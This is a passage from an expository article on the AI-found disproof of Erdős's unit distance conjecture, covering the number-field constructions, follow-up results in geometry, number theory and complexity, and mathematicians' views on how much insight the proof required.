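For any large N, take the largest of these fields for which the limit is at most N. The limit is then at least about √N, so each point has on average at least a constant times N^0.007 partners. By the n^(4/3) bound, a set with this many partners per point must have at least a constant times N^0.021 points. So the theorem holds for some n between N^0.021 and N, up to constant factors. Random subsets containing at least half of the points also have many unit distances, so Sawin gets at least a constant times N^0.021 suitable values of n up to N, though this lower bound is a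 tiny share of all the numbers up to N.

A weaker exponent holds for every sufficiently large N, not just for a sparse sequence. One can place copies of the set far apart until they contain at least N/2 points, then add the remaining points anywhere. The average number of partners is still at least a constant times N^0.007. This gives at least a constant times N^1.007 unit distances, so Erdős's bound fails for every such N.

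An answer by Tseng on MathOverflow, with published code and data, raises the exponent to 1.03158935 for all sufficiently large n. Tseng adds a covering argument to handle the gaps between the set sizes. The resulting bound is n^1.03158935 divided by a constant with nearly 200 digits.

### The size of the sets

None of these constructions gives a set of points that is small enough to draw and better than a square grid. In Sawin's construction, L contains the square roots of all 13 ramified primes, so its degree is at least 2^13 = 8,192. The field generated by these square roots alone meets his conditions. For this field, the limit on the number of points has nearly two million digits, and the theorem guarantees about 10^27,600 partners per point. A square grid with that many points gives about 10^90,000 partners per point.

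With Sawin's exponent, the new sets overtake the grid only when n has on the order of 10^21 digits. If constant factors are ignored, an exponent of 1.03583 gives a factor of n^0.03583, which overtakes the grid's factor when n has on the order of 10^8 digits. But using 39 ramified primes in Sawin's construction would make the degree of L at least 2^39, or about 5.5 × 10^11, so even the smallest sets would be very large.

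For a small number of points, other arrangements, such as copies of a triangle, have more unit distances than the grid, but they can be built without the new number fields.

Emmerich did not produce coordinates for any of his improved constructions. That would require an explicit field from the tower, a way to calculate with its integers, embeddings and ideals, and a procedure for choosing the window and projecting its points into the plane. The figures in his paper show only regular lattices, such as a square grid with spacing 1/√5 that fits 529 points and 1,848 unit distances into a 10 by 10 square.

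## What the result changes in geometry and number theory

The result disproves both forms of Erdős's conjecture, n^(1+o(1)) and the sharper n^(1 + C/log log n). The upper bound of n^(4/3) and the Guth–Katz theorem on distinct distances do not depend on the conjecture, so both still hold.

A theorem that assumes the conjecture is still a valid deduction, but we can no longer use it to determine whether its conclusion is true. The conclusion may still hold. Guth and Katz, for example, proved the conjecture's consequence for distinct distances without assuming the conjecture. Other consequences are false, including one about copies of larger patterns.

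### Copies of triangles and other patterns

The unit distance problem is the two-point case of the problem of how many congruent copies of a pattern n points can contain. For a larger pattern, such as a triangle, fixing the positions of two of its points leaves only the choice of whether to reflect it, so there are at most 4U(n) copies. If the conjecture had been true, no pattern could have had more than n^(1+o(1)) copies.

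Bhattacharya and Goenka (2026), in *Congruent copies of finite patterns in planar point sets*, prove that the number of congruent copies can exceed this limit for every pattern of two or more points. For each pattern there is a δ > 0 such that, for arbitrarily large n, some set of n points contains at least a constant times n^(1+δ) copies.

The lattice and unit steps from Sawin's version of the disproof also produce many equilateral triangles. Sawin's fields contain i and √3, and therefore (1 + √−3)/2. Multiplying by this number rotates the plane by 60 degrees and takes each unit step to another unit step. A point forms an equilateral triangle of side 1 with the two points reached by a step and its rotation. For all large n, this gives a set of n points with at least a constant times n^1.007 such triangles. Erdős and George Purdy had asked how many congruent triangles n points can contain,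 and the exponent of n in the maximum is now known to lie between 1.007 and 4/3.

Some patterns have coordinates outside all of Sawin's fields. For a triangle with corners 0, 1 and z, where z is not the root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients, Bhattacharya and Goenka map each pair of lattice points (x, y) to x + zy. Using pairs roughly squares the number of points without adding any new rotations of the triangle, so δ falls by about half.

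The new theorem shows that every pattern can occur at least n^(1 + c/log log n) times. Peter Brass and János Pach had asked whether this was true, and thought that it probably wasn't for most patterns. Pach's conjecture that some triangle must occur far less often than the equilateral one is still open. The theorem's exponents depend on the pattern, but this may only reflect the method of proof.

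### Sums of two squares in a tower of fields

The unit steps in the disproof also solve an old kind of equation. Suppose u has absolute value 1 in a field L(i), where every embedding of L is real, and the whole number D clears its denominator. Let β = Du, and let β′ be its mirror image. Then

x = β + β′ and y = (β − β′)/i

are both integers of L, and x² + y² = 4ββ′ = 4D². Different unit steps give different pairs (x, y), so 4D² is a sum of two squares in at least as many ways as there are unit steps with denominator D.

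A small example shows why a larger field allows more ways. Apart from order and signs, 29² = 841 is a sum of two squares of ordinary whole numbers in only two ways, 29² + 0² and 21² + 20². The integers of Q(√5) add others, such as

841 = 11² + (12√5)² = (15 + 4√5)² + (10√5 − 6)².

The number 29 has one pair of mirror-image factors in Q(i) and two pairs in Q(i, √5). Each pair allows three choices for 29², so there are three choices in Q(i) and nine in Q(i, √5). Each choice can be multiplied by 1, −1, i or −i, so the total, counting order and signs, rises from 12 to 36.

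With f pairs there would be 3^f choices, but unique factorisation fails in most fields, so many of these choices do not correspond to numbers. Alon and colleagues get around this with the large value D = 101^(2k) from their short proof, where k is about 7.6 × 10^17. In a field L of degree f in their tower, 4D² can be written as a sum of two squares in at least about (2.9 million)^f ways. There are only about 1.2 × 10^19 ways in the ordinary whole numbers, and more than 10^206 in the tower's first field, which has degree 32.

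### Sums and products

When OpenAI published ten further AI-generated results on 1 August, its announcement listed five papers that had followed from the disproof. The best known concerns another Erdős conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, usually credited to him and Szemerédi together. For a finite set A of numbers, A + A is the set of all sums of two elements of A, and AA is the set of all products. The set {1, 2, …, 10} gives only 19 sums but 42 products, while the ten powers of 2 from 1 to 512 give 55 sums but only 19 products. The conjecture is that at least one of the two sets always has nearly the maximum possible size, with at least |A|^(2−o(1)) elements, where |A| is the size of A.

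Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, construct arbitrarily large sets of real numbers for which both A + A and AA have at most |A|^(2−c) elements, for a fixed c > 0. Their construction uses number fields of growing degree d whose embeddings are all real and whose root discriminants stay bounded:

1. Let P be the set of integers of the field whose images under all d embeddings are close to a large number X.
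2. Let G be the set of units whose images all have absolute value between e^(−Y) and e^Y, for a fixed Y. G grows exponentially with d, and the products of two elements of G exceed |G| in number by at most a factor C^d.
3. Let A be the set of all products gp, with g in G and p in P. These are all different if the images of P are close enough to X, so |A| = |G| × |P|.
4. The sums of two elements of A lie in a box not much larger than the one that contains A. There are at most C^d × |A| of them, for some constant C that depends on Y.
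5. The product of g₁p₁ and g₂p₂ is g₁g₂ times p₁p₂. There are at most C^d × |G| values of g₁g₂, where C no longer depends on Y, and at most |P|² values of p₁p₂. So AA has at most C^d × |A|²/|G| elements. If Y is large enough, this is at most |A|²/2^d.

Since |A| grows exponentially with d, the factor 2^d is a fixed power of |A|. Choosing a large X keeps the number of sums close to |A|.

Step 3 requires that no unit other than 1 has all its images close to 1. GPT-5.5 Pro suggested a short proof of this. If every image of a unit u has absolute value between 1/φ and φ, where φ = (1 + √5)/2, then every image of u² + 1/u² − 2 is at least 0 and less than 1. The product of these images is a whole number, so it must be 0, which means u is 1 or −1. According to Bloom and colleagues, almost all the other ideas in the proof came from people.

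The argument uses the disproof's idea of letting the degree of a number field grow while keeping its discriminant under control. It does not need split primes, so fields that Jacques Martinet constructed in 1978 are enough. Units provide all the savings because they do not need absolute value 1 here, whereas they are of almost no use as unit steps in the disproof.

A rough calculation in the paper gives c = 0.00000087. *Ideal-Smooth Sets and an Explicit Upper Bound for the Real Sum-Product Exponent* (2026) addresses the problem of finding an explicit value, using a tower above a field of degree 10. For real numbers, the best proven lower bound on the size of the larger of the two sets has exponent about 1.336, so most of the range between that and 2 is still open.

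The conjecture fails by a much wider margin for sums and products of many elements. Erdős expected a set A to have almost |A|^k distinct sums or almost |A|^k distinct products of k elements. Bloom and colleagues construct sets for which neither number exceeds |A|^(C log k/log log k), for some constant C. They also disprove the sum-product conjecture for remainders modulo large primes.

Erdős was mainly interested in whole numbers, and the sum-product conjecture is still open for them, as Quanta Magazine notes. The new sets need fields whose degree grows like log |A|, whereas whole numbers all lie in a field of degree 1. *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) rules out counterexamples of this kind in any one field. But the result does limit how the conjecture could be proved for whole numbers. Most earlier proofs of weaker bounds use only geometry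 and counting, so they apply to all real numbers. No such proof can reach the exponent 2, because the conjecture is false for real numbers.

### Polynomials with few values

Twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, Cosmin Pohoata announced a counterexample to a conjecture of György Elekes about polynomials. If x and y range over sets of n numbers, x + y can take as few as 2n − 1 values, and so can xy. Elekes conjectured that, up to a constant factor, a polynomial takes at least n^(2−ε) values for every ε > 0 unless it can be written as h(p(x) + q(y)) or h(p(x)q(y)), where h, p and q are polynomials in one variable. *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (Pohoata, 2026) shows that x + y + (x − y)² takes at most n^(2−c) values on some sets of n numbers, for a fixed c > 0 and arbitrarily large n.

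The proof first replaces the polynomial with Q(x + y) + (x − y)², where Q is a product of odd primes. Scaling x and y turns one polynomial into the other without changing the number of values. If x and y are whole numbers and 5 divides Q, the value leaves the same remainder as a square when divided by 5. That remainder can only be 0, 1 or 4, so two fifths of all whole numbers cannot be values. In a field of degree d where 5 splits completely, this restriction applies separately to each of the d prime factors of 5, so the share of possible values falls to (3/5)^d.

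The method also loses a constant factor per dimension, and this factor is larger when the root discriminant is larger. Each prime in Q reduces the share of possible values by a factor of slightly less than 2 per dimension, so enough primes outweigh the loss. The combined reduction must exceed 13D, where D is the bound on the root discriminant. For the bound of 255,255 from the tower of Alon and colleagues, at least 22 split primes are needed. Pohoata chooses these primes once and keeps them fixed as the degree grows.

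Pohoata calls this "vertical" amplification, in contrast to "horizontal" amplification, which uses more and more primes among the ordinary whole numbers. Erdős's grid is horizontal, and it gains only a factor of n^(c/log log n) because the primes keep getting larger. Pohoata expects that the vertical method can improve other results with gains of this size to a fixed power. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) uses fields of high degree in a different way. It fixes a field and then takes larger and larger boxes in it, which requires neither split primes nor a tower with bounded root discriminant.

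### Repeated distances in every large subset

The vertical method also gives a second disproof of the unit distance conjecture. In *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances*, Lee, Pohoata and Zhu (2026) construct sets in which many pairs of points remain the same distance apart even after most of the points are removed. For some constants c, δ > 0 and every n, they find n points such that among any m ≥ 2 of them, some distance occurs at least cm²/n^(1−δ) times. Taking m = n gives a distance that occurs at least cn^(1+δ) times.

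The idea is easiest to see in the square grid. A sum of two squares x² + y² is a multiple of 5 exactly when x − 2y or x + 2y is. Sorting the points of any large subset of the grid by the remainder of x − 2y on division by 5 gives five groups, so at least about a fifth of all pairs lie within a group, and their squared distances are multiples of 5. Sorting by x + 2y gives another fifth. Only a fifth of whole numbers are multiples of 5, so on average these distances occur almost twice as often as they would if all distances were equally common.

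Some pairs are in the same group both times and should be counted only once. With this correction, a prime p still gives a factor of at least 2p/(p + 1), which is 5/3 for p = 5. In a field of degree d where p splits completely, the factor becomes (2p/(p + 1))^d. Enough split primes again make up for the loss from the discriminant.

This proof never constructs a unit step, so it does not need ideal classes, but it does need a stronger condition on the tower. The first proofs need only finitely many split primes, while Lee and colleagues need infinitely many, with the root discriminant staying below the same bound. The theorem of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna provides such a tower.

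Two older questions of Erdős are about subsets, so a single frequent distance in the whole set does not answer them. The first asks how many of n points one can always choose without forming an isosceles triangle. If m chosen points form no such triangle, no point is the same distance from two others, so each distance occurs between at most m/2 pairs. The theorem then limits m to a constant times n^(1−δ), which confirms a conjecture Erdős made in 1980. The second question asks how many points one can always choose so that all the distances between them are different. Here m can be at most a constant times n^(1/2 − δ/2), whereas n points on a line always contain at least a constant times √n such points.

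Sungchul Lee of Seoul National University first found the result on distinct distances separately, using ChatGPT. Pohoata and coauthors had already outlined how to obtain both bounds, and the joint paper gets them from one set of points.

### Communication and algorithms

Two of the papers on OpenAI's list are in theoretical computer science. Goh and Hatami (2026), in *Communication complexity of point-line incidences over the reals*, study a game in which Alice knows one of 2^n possible lines y = ax + b and Bob knows one of 2^n possible points (x, y). Alice and Bob want to find out whether the point is on the line while exchanging as little information as possible.

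When a, b, x and y come from suitable number fields, Alice and Bob need only a constant number of bits if they share random choices and accept a small risk of error. They choose one of the field's embeddings at random and estimate the image of ax + b − y. If the point is not on the line, ax + b − y is a nonzero integer of the field, so the product of its images has absolute value at least 1. Because the images are also bounded, a fixed share of them must be well away from 0. Without randomness, the players need a number of steps proportional to n, even if each step can test whether two long strings are equal. This gap is the largest possible, and the best previous one was between a constant and √n.

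Goh and Hatami built points and lines from the bounded sets of integers used by Bloom and colleagues. The random test requires only a constant number of bits for this construction, compared with about log n for a grid of whole numbers. The points and lines meet no more often than those in the grid, which already comes within a constant factor of the maximum. *Discrepancy of geometric incidences* (2026) extends the method from lines to hyperplanes in higher dimensions.

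The other paper, *Furthest Pair Requires Quadratic Time in Superconstant Dimension under SETH* (Saha, Xu and Ye, 2026), is about finding the two points that are furthest apart among n points in d dimensions. Known algorithms are faster than checking all pairs, but their advantage shrinks as d grows. The paper proves that if d grows with n, however slowly, every algorithm needs n^(2−o(1)) steps, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems.

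Earlier proofs encoded b bits in one number by prescribing its remainders modulo b different primes. The product of b different primes grows faster than c^b for any constant c, which makes the numbers too large. Using a few primes that split into many factors, one can encode the same bits in much smaller numbers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the first version of the proof after Saha and colleagues asked it to apply the disproof's idea to the earlier bound, although it needed several rounds of feedback.

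OpenAI disproved SETH in October 2026 by refuting the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The theorem therefore needs another assumption. Saha and colleagues also prove it from the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis, which follows from SETH but could be true even though SETH is false. Their method of converting one problem into the other is correct whether or not that hypothesis is true.

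### Waves on curved surfaces

In November 2026, number fields of growing degree were also used to settle a question in harmonic analysis, which studies functions as sums of waves. The local Mizohata–Takeuchi conjecture is about waves whose frequencies lie on a curved surface, such as a sphere. Give each point in a ball of radius R a weight. The conjecture limits how strongly a wave can concentrate where the weights are large, in terms of the largest total weight along any straight line. It allows the limit to be exceeded by at most a factor of R^ε, for every ε > 0.

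Cairo, Fenves and colleagues (2026), in *Power loss for the local Mizohata–Takeuchi estimate on smooth hypersurfaces*, prove that for the sphere, the paraboloid and many other surfaces, the factor must be at least a constant times R^α for some fixed α > 0. They start with a small counterexample to a stricter version of the conjecture and combine k copies of it. The gain grows exponentially with k, but the combined example needs about k times as many dimensions.

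Keeping only one coordinate of each point would merge most of the points, as it does with copies of the square grid in the unit distance problem. Cairo and colleagues avoid this by moving the example into the lattice of integers of a number field, where one coordinate determines all the others. The original points do not usually belong to that lattice, so Cairo and colleagues first enlarge the example and replace each point with a box big enough to contain lattice points.

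The Mizohata–Takeuchi conjecture had also been attractive as a step towards understanding how waves on a sphere can overlap. A stronger statement by Elias Stein would have connected the Kakeya and restriction conjectures, two central problems of the field. Stein's statement implies the Mizohata–Takeuchi conjecture, so his statement is also false for these surfaces.

### Distinct distances and three dimensions

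The method does not carry over to every related problem. Will Sawin explains in the paper by Alon and colleagues why it has trouble with distinct distances. To get few distances, one would want many integers of the field that cannot be squared distances. A prime q that stays prime when i is added to the field can help, but it reduces the number of possible squared distances by a factor of at most 1 + 1/q per dimension. In the unit distance problem, a single split prime can give as large a factor as needed.

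Even all 78,498 primes below one million would give a factor of only about 15 per dimension. Controlling that many primes with the Golod–Shafarevich theorem would require more than 500 ramified primes, and the resulting loss per dimension would be a number with hundreds of digits. The possible improvement is also small, because the Guth–Katz theorem limits it to at most a constant times √(log n).

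A similar obstacle arises for unit distances in three-dimensional space. The points of a cubic grid inside a ball of radius n^(1/3) form about n² pairs, but their squared distances are whole numbers no larger than a constant times n^(2/3). Some distance must therefore occur at least a constant times n^(4/3) times, and choosing the distance carefully improves this bound by a factor of log log n. Number fields could improve it further only if many small primes had a favourable effect, but each prime again contributes a factor close to 1.

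### How much geometry gains

Alon writes in the companion paper that the unit distance problem, which may look recreational, is closely related to number theory and algebraic geometry. Victor Wang gives another example. If one measures distance in k dimensions by adding k-th powers instead of squares, counting unit distances in a grid is essentially the same as counting the ways to write a number as a sum of k k-th powers. For k = 4 and above, number theorists do not know how large that count can be.

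In the same paper, Thomas Bloom asks whether we now understand discrete geometry better, and answers "a moderated yes". The disproof showed that number theory has much more to contribute to such problems than people had suspected, and that the number theory involved can be deep. But Bloom thinks some geometers will be disappointed. A proof of the conjecture would probably have required powerful new geometric tools or revealed unexpected structure in point sets, and a counterexample provides neither.

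The papers that followed support both parts of this judgement. Within two months, mathematicians had used number fields of growing degree to settle questions about triangles, repeated distances, polynomials, and sums and products. But these papers all construct examples, and none lowers the n^(4/3) bound. By contrast, the work of Guth and Katz brought unexpected tools into combinatorial geometry, and mathematicians then used them to solve many other problems, as Gowers recalls in the companion paper.

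## How much mathematical insight the proof needed

Most of the disproof's ingredients were already in the literature, including Erdős's grid, the method of sorting products of prime ideals into classes, and the infinite towers of fields. The unfamiliar step was to keep the primes fixed and let the degree of the field grow. Mathematicians disagree about how much insight the proof needed. In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Arul Shankar takes the proof as evidence that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas", while W. T. Gowers suspects that a few short hints would have led an expert most of the way to it.

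### Measuring a proof by its hints

Gowers first heard about the result on a video call and mistakenly thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. The next morning he learned that it was a disproof and was very relieved. A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky. He did not claim that the model had done this.

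To make the difference more precise, Gowers uses an idea from his automatic theorem proving group at Cambridge, "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Gowers replaces the program with a string of hints, written in bits, and the computer with an expert. The difficulty of a proof is then the length of the shortest string from which experts could reconstruct it, so anything they already know adds nothing to the length.

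However, an expert with enough time could do without the hints by trying all 2^k strings of k bits. Gowers therefore suggests measuring difficulty by something like 2^k + t, where t is the time it takes to reconstruct the proof from the hints. Ten bits of hints add 1,024 to this measure and twenty bits add about a million, so longer hints lower it only if they save a great deal of time. He admits the measure needs further corrections, for example because some short hints are very surprising.

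The length also depends on how one writes the hints down. Gowers imagines a book that gives short codes to generic advice that often helps and long codes to advice useful for only one problem.

### The hints for the unit distance problem

Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample. In the imaginary book this could take a single bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof. But the hint gives more than one bit of information to someone who is almost sure that the conjecture is true, because learning something that one had given probability p provides log₂(1/p) bits. For an expert who gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, that is about 4.3 bits. Gowers doesn't state his own probability, but says it was quite low.

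The next hint is to generalise the best known construction. This advice is so common that its code would be very short, and Gowers thinks it would take a mathematician a long way. The best known construction was the square grid, whose points are the Gaussian integers. A natural generalisation replaces the rational numbers with a field L whose embeddings are all real, and Q(i) with L(i). The model used fields of these kinds.

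Gowers asked Will Sawin what would have helped with the next step, and Sawin suggested trying a sequence of number fields of increasing degree while using only prime ideals of bounded norm. Gowers thinks the code for this advice could be fairly short too, even though the advice is very specific out of context, because number fields are already under discussion by this point. Part of the code might be the generic advice to look for a "non-uniform version", which here means using a different field for each set of points instead of one field for all of them.

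Sawin thought this hint would allow substantial progress but would probably not turn the rest of the proof into an exercise, so the list is incomplete. Gowers still thinks the whole string would be fairly short, even allowing for surprise. Many of the remaining ideas were in the literature, so an expert would either know them already or need only to be told to look them up.

Gowers compares the disproof with Guth and Katz's theorem on distinct distances. He guesses that a string of hints for their proof would have been quite a bit longer, because the proof combined several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. The length depends partly on what counts as already known. Guth and Katz used a step from distances in the plane to a problem in three-dimensional space, which Elekes and Sharir had already found, so an expert in 2010 could have looked it up. Gowers calls his comparison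 a hunch and says that he is "speculating wildly", and nobody has worked out the length of either string.

He does not think that a short string of hints makes the result minor. If a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, and the journal had asked him for a quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He adds that no previous AI-generated proof had come close to that standard.

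Gowers also considered whether AI might remain limited to proofs with short hint strings. He thought this could happen only if AI models were for some fundamental reason much less efficient than people at exploring possible hints. He saw no obvious sign of this in the model's reasoning, although he could not rule out that a lot of unseen work lay behind each step. He therefore bet that, if models keep getting cheaper to run, progress would not plateau soon and AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected. Even if progress did stop, he thought people would find it very difficult to compete with AI at solving problems, because proofs that need many hints are very hard for people to find too.

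### Why nobody had found the construction

Thomas Bloom lists four conditions that a human discoverer would have had to meet:

1. The mathematician spends significant time on the unit distance conjecture.
2. They seriously try to disprove it, even though Erdős often said that he believed it.
3. They think that generalising the grid to other number fields is promising enough to spend a lot of time on.
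4. They know enough class field theory to recognise that existing theorems provide the towers of fields.

Each condition is unlikely, and few people who met one would have met the others. The problem is from combinatorial geometry, and class field theory is part of number theory. Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, both number theorists, write that they had not come across the problem before they saw OpenAI's solution. Daniel Litt, who knew the theory of infinite towers well enough to check the proof, had seen the problem only on Bloom's website.

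Bloom says that the model met all four conditions. He was less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and even less surprised when he saw that the construction was a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's. He thinks that AI often gets its most surprising results by continuing with approaches that a person might not think worth the time, and by drawing on a vast range of technical tools.

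Other number fields looked unpromising because, as Sawin explains, every fixed field gives the same leading term as Q(i). A more precise calculation would not have helped. For large windows, the biggest corrections come from the zeros of the field's zeta function, which encodes how its prime ideals are distributed. These corrections are larger than the effect of the class number, and they oscillate, favouring a given field for some window sizes and counting against it for others. They therefore give no reason to prefer one field to another, let alone to try a whole sequence.

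Jacob Tsimerman came closer than most to meeting Bloom's conditions. He had looked for a counterexample in a family of number fields at Boris Alexeev's suggestion, but he calls letting the degree grow "a very scary dynamic". One has to decide how large the primes and the window should be, whether to multiply many primes together, and how much the primes should split. More splitting makes suitable fields harder to construct, and keeping any intuition for how these choices interact is hard.

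Tsimerman's experience suggests that much of the difficulty remains even with Gowers's hints. He was already looking for a counterexample using number fields and had thought of increasing their degree. He made no progress, although he worked on the problem only briefly. He agrees that nothing in the final solution is very surprising, but warns that it is always tempting to call a proof obvious after reading it. Like Gowers, he would have accepted the paper for any journal. He thinks AI systems may have an advantage because they can explore such difficult territory for longer without getting overwhelmed, though he adds that this is not yet reliably true.

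### Could experts have found it?

Wood believes that mathematicians with the expertise behind the companion paper would have found a counterexample if they had come together a month earlier to look for one and had spent as much time on it as they later spent on the model's proof. But nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group, and the experts might not have agreed to join it. Her claim can't be tested now, because the experts know the answer.

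Litt compares the disproof with the short, clever solutions of two other well-known problems. Zeev Dvir proved the finite field Kakeya conjecture, about sets that contain a line in every direction, and Hao Huang proved the sensitivity conjecture, about how strongly the output of a yes-or-no function depends on its inputs. Litt thinks such cases have been rare but that many more may soon turn up. He suggests that the people working on a problem may have settled on a wrong belief or a poor approach, or that the solution may need ideas from a field they do not know. Both explanations apply to the unit distance problem. He finds this uncomfortable, because it suggests that mathematicians have missed some good results because of specialisation.

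Litt also says that people pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results had come from going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them. With the AI approach, far more problems get a serious attempt, but a success on one is weak evidence of the model's insight unless one knows how it did on the others. Wood similarly points out that a published success does not reveal the false proofs that AI systems produce.

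Victor Wang notes that sequences of objects of increasing degree had already been decisive in many problems over finite fields, and over number fields in Iwasawa theory, which studies certain infinite towers of fields. Such sequences also had precedents in combinatorics. So increasing the degree was a known technique, but nobody had successfully applied it to this problem before.

Shankar calls the argument a very "human" proof, though an extremely ingenious one. From the summary of the model's reasoning, he infers some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions. The summary of a single success isn't enough to distinguish these traits, because a model that tends to attempt constructions will seem to have good intuition whenever a conjecture happens to be false.

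It is also hard to tell which ideas the model came up with itself. Wood explains that when a person uses an idea without citing earlier work, readers assume that the person found it independently. They cannot assume this about a model that is in some sense familiar with all the earlier literature. Wang thinks the model probably used the papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

### Searching and knowing where to search

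Gowers returned to the subject in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), after OpenAI announced its ten results in August. He argues that large language models (LLMs) cannot yet be better than all people at every aspect of mathematics, because they work so fast that they would then be producing many more results. The most famous problems they had solved by then, including the unit distance problem and the Jacobian conjecture, had almost all been settled by examples or counterexamples.

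He doubts that the logical form of these problems explains this. Mathematicians need to find objects with particular properties in nearly all research, even when proving general theorems. A proof by induction, for instance, often requires finding a stronger statement that is easier to carry from one step to the next.

His explanation is that LLMs know a great deal of mathematics and can keep trying after many failed attempts. This helps when the best method is to try a lot of ideas, none of them especially new, until one works. One can search for an example this way by testing standard objects, choosing one at random or building one step by step. Other ways of finding an example require more judgement, such as leaving an object's properties open until the argument determines them, trying to prove the opposite and studying where the proof fails, or repeatedly repairing a bad guess.

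Gowers calls this judgement a "nose" for when one is making progress. It matters most when there are so many possible paths that even a computer must abandon most of them early. In his own conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro, promising approaches often looked much worse after careful thought. The model also often said that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising at first but less so after five reductions without obvious progress. He suggests that models might be slow to acquire this judgement because published proofs leave out the failed attempts that came before them, and because a fast searcher has less need to give up on bad paths early. Still, he thinks models will probably acquire it quite soon.

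The disproof does not clearly belong to either kind of search. The model tried many constructions before it reached number fields, which fits trial and error. But in one simple case it chose the object to fit the argument. It left the number of ramified primes open until the end, when it became clear that any sufficiently large number would do.

Gowers says he would be convinced that a model had overcome this limitation if it produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. That problem asks how large a set of points can be without containing three in a line, in a space where each coordinate takes only three values. The solution gave far better bounds than any before it, using a method completely unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying, and other mathematicians soon began to explore what else the method could do.

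### The proofs that followed

Gowers was right in May that progress would not stall, but it is less clear that the later proofs needed ideas of the kind he thought AI lacked. OpenAI announced ten results in August and released papers on 372 more open problems in October, about 9% of the 4,000 it had tried (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). Six of the August results are general theorems and only 21% of the October results are counterexamples, so the models were not limited to finding examples. But experts traced several of the August proofs to existing ideas. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step in constructing a non-sofic group, one that simpler groups cannot approximate in a certain way, combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. The new bound on sphere packing depends on an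 argument from another 2016 paper. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that the proof about quantum games starts where his 2016 paper stopped and adds techniques that specialists in other areas probably knew. The strongest candidate for a new idea is the October proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Frank Calegari says that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis, which places all the nontrivial zeros on the line with real part 1/2. Leech and colleagues note that the paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. None of these four proofs clearly passes Gowers's cap-set test, though they are a small sample of the 382 results.

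On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The most famous problem solved with AI is therefore now one settled by a general theorem rather than a counterexample. But nobody can yet say how much new insight the proof contains, because no person has read all of it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Nobody can apply Gowers's measure yet either, because estimating which hints an expert would need requires understanding the proof.
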